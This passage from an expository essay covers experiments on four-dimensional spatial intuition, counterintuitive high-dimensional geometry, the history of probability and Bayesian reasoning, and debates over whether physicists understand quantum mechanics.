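Wang later pointed out that lengths and angles are one- and two-dimensional properties, which people might judge without grasping the whole object. So in 2014 she asked three adults to judge hypervolume, the four-dimensional counterpart of volume. Their answers again rose with the true values. Andrew Frank questioned whether even this task requires a four-dimensional representation. People may not need one if objects with more hypervolume also tend to look bigger in three dimensions.

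Later experiments used more people or different tasks. In 2018 Takanobu Miwa and colleagues let 12 people explore a hypercube for up to three hours and then steer to given viewpoints around it. Eight people reached at least 70 percent of the viewpoints, three did poorly and one dropped out. In a second test, people saw several views of a hypercube with differently colored sides and had to say, for example, which color was opposite green. Seven of 12 did well. But people could treat the second test as a logic puzzle, because two sides that are visible from outside at the same time can't be opposite each other.

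*Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces* (He, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can see that a moving hypercube keeps its shape. Six students, one of them a co-author, looked at two moving objects and chose the rigid one. The researchers excluded one student who was close to guessing, and the other five were right 65 to 83 percent of the time with a fixed view and 90 to 100 percent when they could move their heads. They were about as accurate with hypercubes as with cubes. Their accuracy did not improve with practice, so they may have been using ordinary vision to notice distortions in the three-dimensional image. He, Nguyen and colleagues call the ability "3 1/2 D perception" and do not claim that anyone experienced a four-dimensional object.

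In the largest study, *Expertise and Experience in VR-supported learning* (2021), Collins, Regenbrecht and Langlotz tested whether knowing the mathematics helps. They gave 70 people ten minutes to turn a hypercube with hand controllers. Twenty-two were experts, mainly from mathematics and physics departments. When the experts judged a shape to be a genuine hypercube, they were right 61 percent of the time before the session and 74 percent after it. The other participants went from 57 to 64 percent. The experts also solved more matching puzzles the second time (3.8 of 8, up from 3.1), while the others hardly improved. Knowing the mathematics gave people little feel for hypercubes at first but seems to have helped them learn. However, everyone took the same tests twice, so some of the gain may come from practice at the tests. One expert admitted to trying one axis after another to see what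 worked.

Whether any of this shows spatial intuition depends partly on the standard. *What counts as the evidence for three-dimensional and four-dimensional spatial representations?* (Wang and Street, 2013) accepts any above-chance performance on new shortcut or spatial reasoning tasks, even if it is inaccurate or biased and people handle each dimension separately. People meet that standard, but so would a player who remembered three turns and ignored all the lengths. Ogmen and colleagues want researchers to rule out such strategies first. They also mention people who learned to ride bicycles through city streets while wearing glasses that turned everything upside down, though the world generally still looked upside down to them. People may likewise learn to act correctly in four dimensions without ever seeing them.

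The experiments show that some people can learn within hours to use information about a fourth dimension well enough to do particular tasks. Most of the experiments had between three and twelve participants, and none has yet shown that people can gain the quick, general sense of direction in four dimensions that they have in a building.

### Where three-dimensional intuition fails

Practice with a hypercube would be little help in a space of twenty or a thousand dimensions, where even the simplest shapes behave strangely. Take a ball of radius 1. Its volume is 3.14 in two dimensions (the area of a circle) and 4.19 in three. Write Vₙ for the volume in n dimensions. Calculus gives

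Vₙ = (2π/n) × Vₙ₋₂.

The factor 2π/n is more than 1 up to n = 6 and less than 1 after that, so the volumes rise at first and then fall toward zero. The table also shows the fraction of the smallest surrounding cube (side length 2) that the ball fills.

| Dimension | Volume of ball | Share of cube filled | Center of cube to corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.14 | 79% | 1.41 |
| 3 | 4.19 | 52% | 1.73 |
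| 4 | 4.93 | 31% | 2.00 |
| 5 | 5.26 | 16% | 2.24 |
| 10 | 2.55 | 0.25% | 3.16 |
| 20 | 0.026 | 0.0000025% | 4.47 |

The peak at five dimensions depends on the choice of radius, so it is less meaningful than it looks. A ball of diameter 1, for example, has its greatest volume in one dimension. But for any radius, the ball fills a smaller share of the cube that encloses it as dimensions are added. The middle of each face stays one radius from the center while the corners move farther away, and a cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, so in high dimensions nearly all of the cube's volume is outside the ball.

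In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If you pick two arrows of length 1 at random, you can choose the axes so that the first arrow is (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine of the angle between the arrows is then the first coordinate of the second arrow. The squares of that arrow's n coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/n. The cosine is therefore typically about 1/√n in size. In 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01, which puts the angle within about half a degree of 90.

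The third example is a geometry puzzle. A square with sides of length 4 has a circle of radius 1 in each corner. Each circle touches its two neighbors, and the gap in the middle has room for a circle of radius about 0.41. In three dimensions, eight balls of radius 1 fit into the corners of a cube with sides of length 4, and the ball in the middle has a radius of about 0.73. In ten or more dimensions, the middle ball extends outside the cube, although it seems obvious that the corner balls would keep it inside.

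To check, put the center of the n-dimensional cube at the origin, so that every coordinate of a point in the cube lies between −2 and 2. A corner ball of radius 1 that touches the nearest faces has its center 1 unit from each of them, so its center is (±1, ±1, …, ±1). There is one such ball for each choice of signs, 2ⁿ in all. Two neighbors differ in one sign, so their centers are 2 apart and they just touch. The distance from the origin to the center of any corner ball is

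√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √n.

The last unit of that distance lies inside the corner ball. A ball around the origin that just touches all the corner balls therefore has radius

√n − 1.

Each face of the cube is 2 units from the origin. The middle ball's radius is √n − 1, so it reaches the faces when n = 9. In ten dimensions its radius is 2.16, so it pokes out through every face. From 1,206 dimensions on, it has more volume than the cube.

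The corner balls still touch their neighbors, but they no longer block the middle of each face. The middle of one face is the point (2, 0, …, 0), and its distance from the nearest corner ball's center is √(1² + (n − 1) × 1²) = √n. Subtracting the ball's radius of 1 leaves a gap of only 0.41 in two dimensions but 2.16 in ten, so in ten dimensions the middle ball has plenty of room to get through.

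### How specialists cope

Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer and a great-grandson of Charles Howard Hinton, advises students working in fourteen dimensions to picture three and say "fourteen" to themselves very loudly. This is often safe because any two arrows lie in a common plane, so a drawing on paper can show their lengths and the angle between them exactly, however many dimensions the space has.

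A well-chosen drawing can even make the puzzle about the balls obvious. If you cut the ten-dimensional cube with the plane through its center that contains the directions (1, 0, …, 0) and (0, 1, …, 1), the slice is a rectangle 4 units wide and 12 units tall. People get the puzzle wrong because they imagine a square instead. Four of the corner balls appear in the slice as circles of radius 1, centered 1 unit to the left or right of the middle and 3 units above or below it. The circle that fits between them has radius 2.16 and visibly sticks out of the rectangle's long sides.

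Specialists also translate geometry into subjects they already have good intuitions about. The mathematician Terence Tao suggests thinking of a one-megapixel image as a point in a million-dimensional space. Nearly perpendicular directions become unsurprising if you replace the arrows with two records of 10,000 coin flips, writing 1 for heads and −1 for tails. The sum in the angle formula is then the number of flips on which the records agree minus the number on which they disagree. Two unrelated records agree about half the time, so the sum is close to zero compared with 10,000, and the angle is close to 90 degrees.

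With experience, specialists correct their expectations about high-dimensional shapes. For example, they learn to expect most of a ball's volume to lie near its surface. Shrinking the radius by 1 percent multiplies the volume by 0.99ⁿ in n dimensions, so in a thousand dimensions less than a hundredth of a percent of the volume remains. The mathematician Vitali Milman recommends drawing high-dimensional cubes and similar bodies with long thin spikes. The drawing wrongly suggests that they curve inward, but it gives a better idea of where the volume is.

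Specialists have some intuition for thousands of dimensions, if intuition means fast, reliable judgment without calculation. They do not need to picture a thousand dimensions to say at once that two random directions there will be nearly perpendicular. Most can also explain why, so they are not just recalling a memorized fact. Their judgments are less reliable in unfamiliar cases.

In 1956 Herbert Busemann and Clinton Petty asked a question about two convex bodies, each symmetric about its center. If every slice through the center of the first is smaller than the matching slice of the second, must the first have less volume? Mathematicians eventually proved that the answer is yes up to four dimensions and no from five on, though it sounds as if it should always be yes. Keith Ball showed in the 1980s that a cube and a ball give a counterexample in ten dimensions. If both have volume 1, every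 central slice of the ball measures about 1.420, while no central slice of the cube exceeds √2, or about 1.414. A very slightly smaller ball has less volume than the cube but still has larger slices. The four-dimensional case was settled last. Gaoyong Zhang published a proof in 1994 that the answer there was no, and in 1999 a proof that it was yes.

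## Why did probability come so late, and how well do people reason with it now?

People have thrown dice for about five thousand years, and before that they threw the ankle bones of sheep. The Roman emperor Claudius wrote a book on dice games. Yet the earliest known text that correctly counts the ways three dice can fall is a Latin poem from about 1250, and historians usually date the theory of probability to 1654.

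Gamblers must have noticed a good deal about chance without any theory. According to *The Cultural Evolution of Games of Chance*, a study of gambling in China, experienced players can tell that two dice add up to 6 more often than to 2. The hard step was turning that feeling into numbers they could calculate with.

Probability is hard partly because you have to count the right things. Around 1620 Galileo explained why three dice make 10 slightly more often than 9. The totals look equally likely because six combinations of numbers add up to each, but the combinations themselves are not equally likely. 3, 3, 3 can happen in only one way, while 3, 3, 4 can happen in three, because any of the three dice may show the 4. If you keep track of which die shows what, 25 of the 216 possible throws make 9 and 27 make 10. Almost a century later, Leibniz still thought that two dice were as likely to make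 12 as 11, although 11 is twice as likely.

### The interrupted game

Two players stake 32 coins each, and the first to win three rounds takes all 64. Each has an even chance in every round. They have to stop when one has won two rounds and the other has won one. How should they split the money?

In 1494 the Italian mathematician Luca Pacioli divided such stakes in proportion to the rounds already won, which here gives the leader two thirds, or about 43 coins. Niccolò Tartaglia objected in 1556 that this rule would give everything to a player who had won the only round so far, however long the match was supposed to be. He had no rule that everyone would accept, and thought the question was more for a judge than a mathematician.

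Fermat and Pascal solved it in letters in the summer of 1654. Pascal looked one round ahead. If the leader wins the next round, he gets all 64 coins. If he loses, the players are level and should take 32 each. So the leader is sure of 32 coins and has an even chance of winning the other 32. He should get half of those, for a total of 48, and his opponent should get the remaining 16.

The same step works for earlier positions. A player who leads by two rounds to none will either win 64 coins or drop to the position just described, which is worth 48, so he should get 56. A player who leads by one to none will move to a position worth either 56 or 32, so he should get 44.

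Pierre de Fermat imagined that the players went on for two more rounds whatever happened. There are four equally likely results: the leader wins both rounds, only the first, only the second, or neither. He wins the match in three of the four, so his fair share is three quarters of the 64, or 48.

Pascal showed this method to another mathematician, Gilles de Roberval, who objected that nobody would play the second round if the leader had won the first. The method can still include that round, because it can't change who has won. Leaving it out gives three possible results: the leader wins at once, loses and then wins, or loses twice. These are not equally likely, because the leader wins at once half the time, so it would be wrong to give him two thirds of the money. A hundred years later, d'Alembert made the same mistake of treating three such results as equally likely. In the French *Encyclopédie*,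 he put the chance of at least one head in two tosses of a coin at two thirds.

Pacioli divided the stakes according to what had already happened in the game, while Pascal used what could still happen. To accept Pascal's rule, the players must agree that a round they will never play has a definite value in coins.

### Why nobody did it earlier

The philosopher Ian Hacking made the late arrival of probability a famous puzzle in *The Emergence of Probability* (1975). He found the usual explanations inadequate. Some ancient dice were balanced well enough to make the calculations useful, and the arithmetic for simple games is easy, so a Roman who knew a little probability could have become very rich by gambling.

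Hacking himself thinks people lacked the concept. Probability now means both how often something happens in the long run and how strongly the evidence supports a belief. According to Hacking, a "probable" opinion before about 1660 was one that respected authorities approved of, and people had no concept of evidence that supports a conclusion without proving it. Physicians and alchemists, who could prove very little, relied on signs such as fevers, and came to think of these signs as testimony from nature. Some signs turn out right more often than others, so people began to judge a sign by how often it was right, and Hacking thinks this joined the two meanings. In 1662 Antoine Arnauld, who later wrote the puzzle about negative numbers, and Pierre Nicole published a logic textbook in which they told people terrified of thunder to consider how rarely lightning kills anyone.

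Daniel Garber and Sandy Zabell replied in 1979 that both sides are much older. Cicero had already described the probable as what usually happens. Quintilian, who taught rhetoric in Rome in the first century CE, discussed how far to trust signs that fall short of proof, such as blood on a man's clothes, which may point to murder but may also come from a nosebleed.

James Franklin added many more examples in *The Science of Conjecture* (2001). Medieval lawyers counted two good witnesses as full proof and one as half proof. Merchants set prices for insuring ships, and theologians argued about how probable an opinion had to be before someone could act on it. Franklin argued that people had long used words to reason well about uncertainty, and that Fermat and Pascal applied mathematics to one small part of it.

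These examples make it hard to believe that the concept was missing. They also make the delay more puzzling, because if merchants could price the risk of a shipwreck, someone should have been able to price a throw of the dice. The delay may simply be due to the difficulty of the calculation and how few people attempted it. One has to divide a game into equally likely cases and count them correctly, and Roberval, Leibniz and d'Alembert all got this wrong after others had shown how to do it. Few people with the necessary skill seem to have tried before the sixteenth century. Cardano tried then, but his book on gambling wasn't printed until 1663.

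### What people had to accept next

Christiaan Huygens published the first textbook on probability in 1657. He started from the idea that an uncertain prospect has a fair price. If you have equal chances of getting 3 coins and 7 coins, your position is worth 5 coins, even though you will never receive exactly 5.

Dice have equally likely cases because their sides are alike, but nobody can list the equally likely cases of an illness. Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi* (1713) showed that one can estimate such chances from experience. Suppose an urn holds three white pebbles for every two black ones, and you draw one at a time, putting each back. Bernoulli proved that if you draw enough pebbles, the share that are white will almost certainly be as close to 60 percent as you like. He calculated that 25,550 draws would make the odds more than 1,000 to 1 that the share falls between 58 and 62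 percent. Later mathematicians showed that about a quarter as many draws are enough.

Averaging was a surprisingly difficult idea. In the 1740s Leonhard Euler had dozens of observations of Jupiter and Saturn, made over more than a century, but he hesitated to combine them because he thought the errors would add up. They do in the worst case, when all the errors go the same way. But independent errors usually cancel in part, so the average of 100 observations typically has an error only a tenth as large as that of a single observation. In 1755 Thomas Simpson was still arguing against astronomers who trusted one careful observation as much as the average of many. Pierre-Simon Laplace later worked out the general theory, including how to reason back from observations to their probable causes. He thought chance was just a name for human ignorance, a view that became much harder to hold after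 quantum mechanics.

In the 1830s the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet applied the mathematics of measurement errors to people. The number of murders in France hardly changed from year to year, although each murderer had his own reasons. Quetelet later showed that the chest sizes of 5,738 Scottish soldiers followed the same bell-shaped curve as errors in astronomy, as if each soldier were an inaccurate copy of an average man. Readers had to accept that events that were unpredictable individually could be regular in large numbers, and some worried that this regularity left no room for free will.

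In 1886, Francis Galton compared the heights of 928 adults with those of their parents. Children of unusually tall parents were also tall, but on average only about two thirds as far above the norm as their parents. Unusually tall children also have parents who are, on average, closer to the norm than they are. A biological force that pulls families toward the middle may seem a natural explanation, but it couldn't produce this second pattern because no force can act backward in time. Both patterns are examples of regression to the mean, which appears whenever two measurements are related but not perfectly.

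Ronald Fisher, an English statistician, introduced chance into experiments on purpose. In his best-known example, from 1935, a lady says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. She gets eight cups in random order and has to pick out the four that had milk poured first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, so if she were guessing, she would get them all right only one time in 70. Because the order is random, the experimenter can be sure of this figure without knowing what else might make the cups taste different.

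### When the theory had to agree with common sense

Lorraine Daston's *Classical Probability in the Enlightenment* (1988) argues that the mathematicians from Pascal to Laplace were trying to turn the judgment of reasonable people into a method of calculation that others could follow. They modeled it on contract law, in which judges had to decide a fair price for an annuity or a share in a risky voyage. This is why Huygens began with fair prices. Laplace wrote in 1814 that probability theory was "nothing more than good sense reduced to a calculus".

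If that was the aim, a result that no sensible person would accept counted against the theory. In one such case, the St. Petersburg game, you toss a coin until it lands heads. You win 1 coin if this happens on the first toss, 2 if it happens on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. By Huygens's method, a ticket for this game is worth

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …,

which grows without limit. But nobody in his right mind would pay a fortune for it. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli changed the theory and said that people should count what money is worth to them, which grows more slowly than the amount.

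After the French Revolution, it was harder to believe that all reasonable people judge alike, and by about 1840 many mathematicians defined probability by frequencies, so it no longer had to match anyone's judgment. In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found large differences between people's judgments and probability theory, and concluded that people were making mistakes.

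### What people can do without lessons

People seem to have some sense of probability without being taught. Laura Fontanari and colleagues tested Mayan adults in Guatemala who had never been to school. Medical Xpress' *Humans could have an innate sense of probability, research shows* (2014) describes one task with eight chips, four round and four square, of which five were one color and three another. In one round, people bet on a chip's color before the experimenter drew it. In another, the experimenter drew a chip and revealed only its shape before asking for the bet. If all four square chips and one round chip are red, and the other three round chips are green, red is the better bet at first, but green is better once you hear that the chip is round. The unschooled adults did about as well as Mayan schoolchildren and Italian adults.

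*Basic understanding of posterior probability* explains how they could do this without arithmetic. They only had to see that one color could come up in more ways than the other, and people can roughly compare small collections without schooling. Saying that the chance is 5 in 8 takes more than a rough comparison. Rakoczy and colleagues (2014) argue that the basic ability is older than our species, because apes seem to have it too. Babies also expect a random sample to resemble the collection it comes from.

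This intuition is easily misled. In 1994, Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein reported on a game that students won by drawing a red bean. Many would rather draw from a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 than from one with 1 in 10. Some knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

### The screening problem

The following problem is harder. One percent of 40-year-old women who go for routine screening have breast cancer. If a woman has it, the probability that her mammogram is positive is 80 percent. If she does not, the probability of a positive mammogram is 9.6 percent. A woman in this group tests positive. How likely is it that she has cancer?

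With percentages, you need Bayes' theorem. Divide the probability of having cancer and testing positive by the total probability of testing positive:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 = 0.078, or 7.8 percent.

Most people guess far too high. David Eddy reported in 1982 that 95 out of 100 physicians put the answer to a similar problem between 70 and 80 percent. They seem to have confused the chance of a positive test given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive test.

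Now think of 1,000 women.

| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No cancer | 95 | 895 | 990 |
| Total | 103 | 897 | 1,000 |

In the table, 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again 7.8 percent. The answer is so low because there are 99 healthy women for every woman with cancer, so even the small share of healthy women who wrongly test positive far outnumber the women with cancer.

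Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies. They come from following one group of people without fixing in advance how many are ill. If you instead imagined 100 women with cancer and 100 without, you would count 80 correct positives and about 10 false ones, and the risk would seem to be nearly 90 percent.

In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students in Salzburg who didn't know Bayes' theorem. An answer counted as right only if it was exact and the student showed a valid way of getting it. Students got 16 percent of the problems right when the information was in percentages and 46 percent when it was in counts. With a shorter version that gave only the equivalents of the 8 and the 103, these figures rose to 28 and 50 percent.

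In a second study, replacing "the probability is 1 percent" with "1 percent of women" did not help, so mentioning groups of people isn't enough. The numbers have to be counts that keep their proportions. Counts also help physicians. In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), physicians got 46 percent of answers right on four diagnostic problems when the numbers were given as counts. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer had earlier reported about 10 percent with probabilities.

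Other researchers have usually found lower scores. McDowell and Jacobs tried to reconcile twenty years of this research in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (2016). In their meta-analysis the following year, people solved an average of 4 percent of the problems when these gave probabilities and 24 percent when they gave natural frequencies. The Salzburg students may have done better partly because they were paid, spent more than an hour on their first set of problems and had to write down their reasoning. Kaplan and Du found no benefit from changing the format in an ordinary statistics class.

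So changing the notation multiplies the success rate by about six, but three quarters of people still fail. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) found in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* that many of their students converted the counts back into probabilities and then got stuck on the harder calculation. School had taught them that probability problems call for percentages and formulas.

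There are two main explanations for why counts help some people. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that the human mind evolved to keep track of how often things happen, long before anyone had percentages. A physician who had never learned to write could remember 8 patients who had both a symptom and a disease and 95 who had only the symptom, and she would need nothing else to judge how likely the next patient with the symptom was to have the disease. The rival explanation is that counts make it easy to see that the 8 patients are part of the 103 with the symptom, and that people then work out the answer deliberately. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer tested the two explanations against each other in *Ecological rationality or nested sets*.

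*Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found that among 342 college students, counts helped mainly those who were already good with numbers. An automatic ability that everyone inherits should help people more evenly, so this result favors the second explanation. It doesn't rule out the first, because even students with such an ability would have to read the problem and form the right fraction.

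### What training adds

Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001), in *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours*, used a computer tutorial to compare two lessons. Some students learned to put probabilities into Bayes' formula. Others learned to turn the probabilities into counts and arrange them in a tree or a grid. Both lessons worked at first. Five weeks later, the typical student who had learned to use counts still solved about 90 percent of the problems, while the typical student who had learned the formula solved about 20 percent. The 90 percent is much better than the 24 percent in the meta-analysis, where most people had counts but no lessons. However, the students knew that the test covered the tutorial's subject.

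Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, set a harder test by examining whether people use what they have learned when nobody mentions probability. They taught people the law of large numbers, the principle that larger random samples tend to be closer to the truth. The full lesson took about 25 minutes and included drawing gumballs from an urn. In the first experiment, 347 adults and high school students commented on everyday situations, such as choosing a college after one visit. People without training mentioned chance or sample size in 42 percent of their answers. Those who had the full lesson did so in 64 percent, and were more often correct when they did. Training helped as much with personal choices as with slot machines, although untrained people mentioned chance or sample size much less often when discussing personal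 choices.

They took this test immediately after the lesson, so Fong and colleagues also ran a disguised test. They telephoned 193 men taking a statistics course, half in the first week and half in the last, saying it was for a survey about sports. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. Many people say that success has made him lazy. The statistical answer, which is Galton's, is that a player wins the award partly because he had an exceptionally good year, and his next year will probably be closer to his usual level. Sixteen percent gave this kind of answer at the start of the course and 37 percent at the end. On another question the share rose from 50 to 70 percent, but on two others the course had no effect.

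The training did transfer to a new setting, but after a semester nearly two thirds of the students still missed the point about the rookie. Ploger and Wilson (1991), in *Statistical Reasoning*, raised the same problem with a later experiment by Fong and Richard Nisbett, in which most students did not apply their training even though the average improved. In that experiment, training on one subject carried over fully to another on the same day but less well two weeks later.

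Longer training seems to help more. When Fong and colleagues asked why a return visit to a restaurant is usually disappointing after a superb first meal, only about 5 percent of students who had not studied statistics suggested that the first meal had been lucky, compared with 80 percent of a group made up mostly of scientists with doctorates. The scientists may also have been better at such problems to begin with. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett found that graduate school had large effects on reasoning in psychology and medicine, where students constantly deal with variable evidence about people. Graduate school in chemistry had no such effect.

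Even people who are very skilled with probability can have poor intuition about it. Paul Erdős used probability to prove many theorems in pure mathematics. In 1995 his friend Andrew Vázsonyi told him about a game show in which a car is behind one of three doors. You pick a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. You can then keep your door or switch to the remaining one. Erdős insisted that switching makes no difference. But if 300 people play and all of them switch, the 100 or so who first picked the car lose and the rest win. Vázsonyi convinced him with a computer simulation, but Erdős was annoyed that it didn't show why switching helps.

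## Do physicists understand quantum mechanics or only use it?

Quantum mechanics, the theory of light and matter that physicists worked out in the 1920s, predicts probabilities, but they do not behave like the probabilities of dice. When a die lies under a cup, one face is already on top, and the probability of one sixth only reflects that the players don't know which. Engineers rely on quantum mechanics to design lasers and computer chips, yet physicists still disagree about what it implies is happening, and some of the best have said that nobody understands it.

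Physicists probably understand quantum mechanics better than "only use it" suggests. Experienced physicists can often predict a result and explain it without doing the full calculation. But they have no agreed interpretation of the theory comparable to the plane as an interpretation of complex numbers. Many students finish a course able to do the calculations and not much else.

### Three filters

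Light vibrates at right angles to the direction in which it travels, and physicists call the direction of vibration its polarization. A polarizing filter, like the lenses of some sunglasses, is set to one direction. If you put a horizontal filter behind a vertical one, no light gets through both. But adding a diagonal filter between them lets some light through. If the filters are perfect, a quarter of the light that passed the vertical filter comes out at the end.

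Nineteenth-century physicists could explain this by treating light as a wave and saying that each filter removes part of it. But light arrives in indivisible units called photons, and a detector registers either a whole photon or none. About one in four of the photons that pass the vertical filter gets through the other two.

Quantum theory describes a photon's polarization by an arrow of length 1, called its state. In the notation that the physicist Paul Dirac introduced in 1939, the horizontal, vertical and diagonal states are

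|H⟩ = (1, 0), |V⟩ = (0, 1), |D⟩ = (1/√2, 1/√2).

The symbol ⟨D|V⟩ means that you multiply the matching coordinates of the two arrows and add the results. A photon in state V passes a diagonal filter with probability ⟨D|V⟩², and if it passes, its new state is D. (Coordinates can also be complex numbers, in which case you square the size of the result.) So

⟨H|V⟩ = 0, and no light passes the horizontal filter directly after the vertical one;

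⟨D|V⟩ = 1/√2, so half the photons pass the diagonal filter;

⟨H|D⟩ = 1/√2, so half of those pass the horizontal filter.

Half of a half is a quarter. The horizontal filter lets some photons through because they are no longer vertically polarized when they reach it.

Dirac's notation lets you write the whole experiment as ⟨H|D⟩⟨D|V⟩ and read it from right to left, from vertical through diagonal to horizontal. The product is ½, and its square, ¼, is the probability of that outcome. The notation doesn't depend on a choice of coordinates, so you can treat |V⟩ as a combination of two diagonal states when convenient. The same rules work for the energy of an atom. *Teaching Quantum Formalism and Postulates to First-Year Undergraduates* (2024) introduces the notation with ordinary arrows, before students meet any quantum physics.

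The notation also makes it easy to calculate something stranger. Replace the diagonal filter with a crystal that sends light polarized along the two diagonals, D and A, down separate paths, and use a second crystal to bring the paths together again. If each photon simply took one path, half of the photons would then pass the horizontal filter. In fact none do, provided that the paths are equally long and nothing records which one a photon took. Quantum theory adds the products for the two paths before squaring. With |A⟩ = (−1/√2, 1/√2), this gives

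⟨H|D⟩⟨D|V⟩ + ⟨H|A⟩⟨A|V⟩ = ½ − ½ = 0.

With dice, a second way of getting a result can only make that result more likely. Here it makes the result impossible.

### Why no everyday picture fits

In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test whether each photon carries hidden instructions for every filter it might meet, with quantum theory describing only our ignorance of them. Physicists usually use a version known as CHSH, which John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published in 1969.

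A source sends one photon of a pair to Alice and the other to Bob, who are far apart. Alice sets her filter to one of two angles, chosen at random, and Bob does the same with two angles of his own. Each writes down +1 if the photon passes and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose that the photons carry instructions, and that nothing Alice does affects Bob's result. Then Alice's photon has definite answers A and A′ for her two angles, and Bob's has B and B′ for his. Now consider

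S = AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

If B and B′ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, it is the other way around. So S is 2 or −2 for every pair, and its average cannot exceed 2. Alice and Bob can measure only one of the four products on each pair, but they choose their angles at random, so they can estimate each product's average from a different set of pairs.

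Quantum theory allows pairs of photons whose polarizations are entangled, meaning that the pair has a joint state but neither photon has a state of its own. In one such state, if Alice's photon passes her filter, Bob's behaves as if it were polarized in that same direction, so it passes a filter at an angle θ to hers with probability cos²θ, by the same rule as before. The average product of their results is cos²θ − sin²θ, or cos 2θ. If Alice uses angles of 0 and 45 degrees and Bob uses 22.5 and −22.5, three of the four combinations are 22.5 degrees apart and each give an average of 0.707. The fourth, 45 and −22.5, gives −0.707. Subtracting it from the sum of the other three gives S = 2√2, or about 2.83, the most that quantum theory allows.

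Alain Aspect and his colleagues in Paris measured about 2.70 in 1982. Experiments in 2015 also found values above 2, with detectors good enough and stations far enough apart to rule out the most obvious alternative explanations.

So an account can't be right if it says both that photons' measurement results are fixed in advance and that distant events don't influence each other. Physicists can still hold that photons have definite properties if they accept instant influences across any distance, though nobody can use these to send a message. They can also deny that each measurement has a single result, but neither option resembles how balls, waves or dice behave.

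### Whether a theory must be picturable

Long before Bell, physicists argued about whether quantum theory should give a picture of what happens inside the atom. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg proposed a theory of the atom that left out the paths of electrons. It used tables of numbers to relate measurable quantities, such as the frequency and brightness of the light atoms give off. A few months later, Erwin Schrödinger described electrons as waves instead. Physicists already knew how to calculate with waves, so most found his theory much easier to use.

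According to *Causality and relativity in quantum physics*, Schrödinger said he had been discouraged, if not repelled, by Heisenberg's theory, partly because he couldn't visualize it. Heisenberg found the physical part of Schrödinger's theory repulsive. They argued over *Anschaulichkeit*. In *Quantum Theory at the Crossroads*, Bacciagaluppi and Valentini explain that this German word means a theory is easy to comprehend, with or without a literal picture. For Schrödinger, it meant being able to follow what happens in space and time.

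Schrödinger had a practical point. De Haro and de Regt (2018), in *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity?*, conclude that physicists became worse at solving problems, at least for a while, when they gave up visualization. But his picture of a physical wave soon became hard to defend, because the wave for one electron fits in ordinary space, while the wave for two needs six dimensions, three for each. In 1926 Max Born proposed that the wave gives the probability of finding a particle in each place, which made it even harder to think of as a physical ripple. By then Schrödinger had shown that the two theories give the same answers.

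Heisenberg responded by redefining *anschaulich*. In his 1927 paper on the uncertainty principle, he said we have an *anschaulich* understanding of a theory when we can think through its experimental consequences qualitatively in simple cases and see that it does not contradict itself. *Uncertainty from Heisenberg to Today* (2019) expresses doubt that this convinced his critics.

The philosopher Henk de Regt later based a general account of scientific understanding on a similar idea, partly because of this dispute. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) gives the criterion he developed with Dennis Dieks: a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognize its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. Pictures can help with this, but scientists with other skills may not need them. As *Understanding and Interpretations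 of Quantum Mechanics* (2024) explains, de Regt thinks intelligibility is an ability and the standards for it change over time.

One could test this with the filters by replacing the single diagonal filter with eight, each turned ten degrees further than the last. A person who understands the example will expect more light to get through, because each filter turns the polarization a little and blocks very little. The calculation gives 76 percent instead of 25.

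De Regt's criterion tests whether someone can foresee results, which explanatory understanding requires, but not whether they can say why a result holds. Schrödinger could object that ancient astronomers also foresaw a good deal with an earth-centered theory, so we can't learn what the world is like from foresight alone.

### The case that physicists only calculate

Richard Feynman, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the quantum theory of light and electrons, told an audience in 1964 that he could safely say nobody understands quantum mechanics. He contrasted it with relativity, which many people understood after reading Einstein's paper. He advised his listeners not to keep asking how nature can be like that, because nobody had found an answer.

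In 1989 the physicist David Mermin summed up the standard attitude to quantum mechanics as "shut up and calculate", but he added that he would not shut up himself.

The historian David Kaiser traces some of this attitude to crowded classrooms. American physics departments grew rapidly after the Second World War. Kaiser compared course notes from the period and found that teachers with large classes tended to concentrate on calculation and drop questions of interpretation, which are hard to lecture on and to grade. Teachers with small classes kept more of these questions.

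In 2025 the journal *Nature* asked researchers what they think quantum mechanics means. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports that more than 1,100 people, mostly physicists, replied. The table shows which interpretations they favored.

| Interpretation | Main idea | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | Properties are not fixed until someone measures them | 36% |
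| Epistemic | The theory describes information, not physical reality | 17% |
| Many worlds | Every possible result happens, each in its own branch | 15% |
| Bohmian | Particles have definite paths, and a wave guides them | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | Spread-out states sometimes become definite by themselves | 4% |
| Relational | States describe only relations between systems | 4% |

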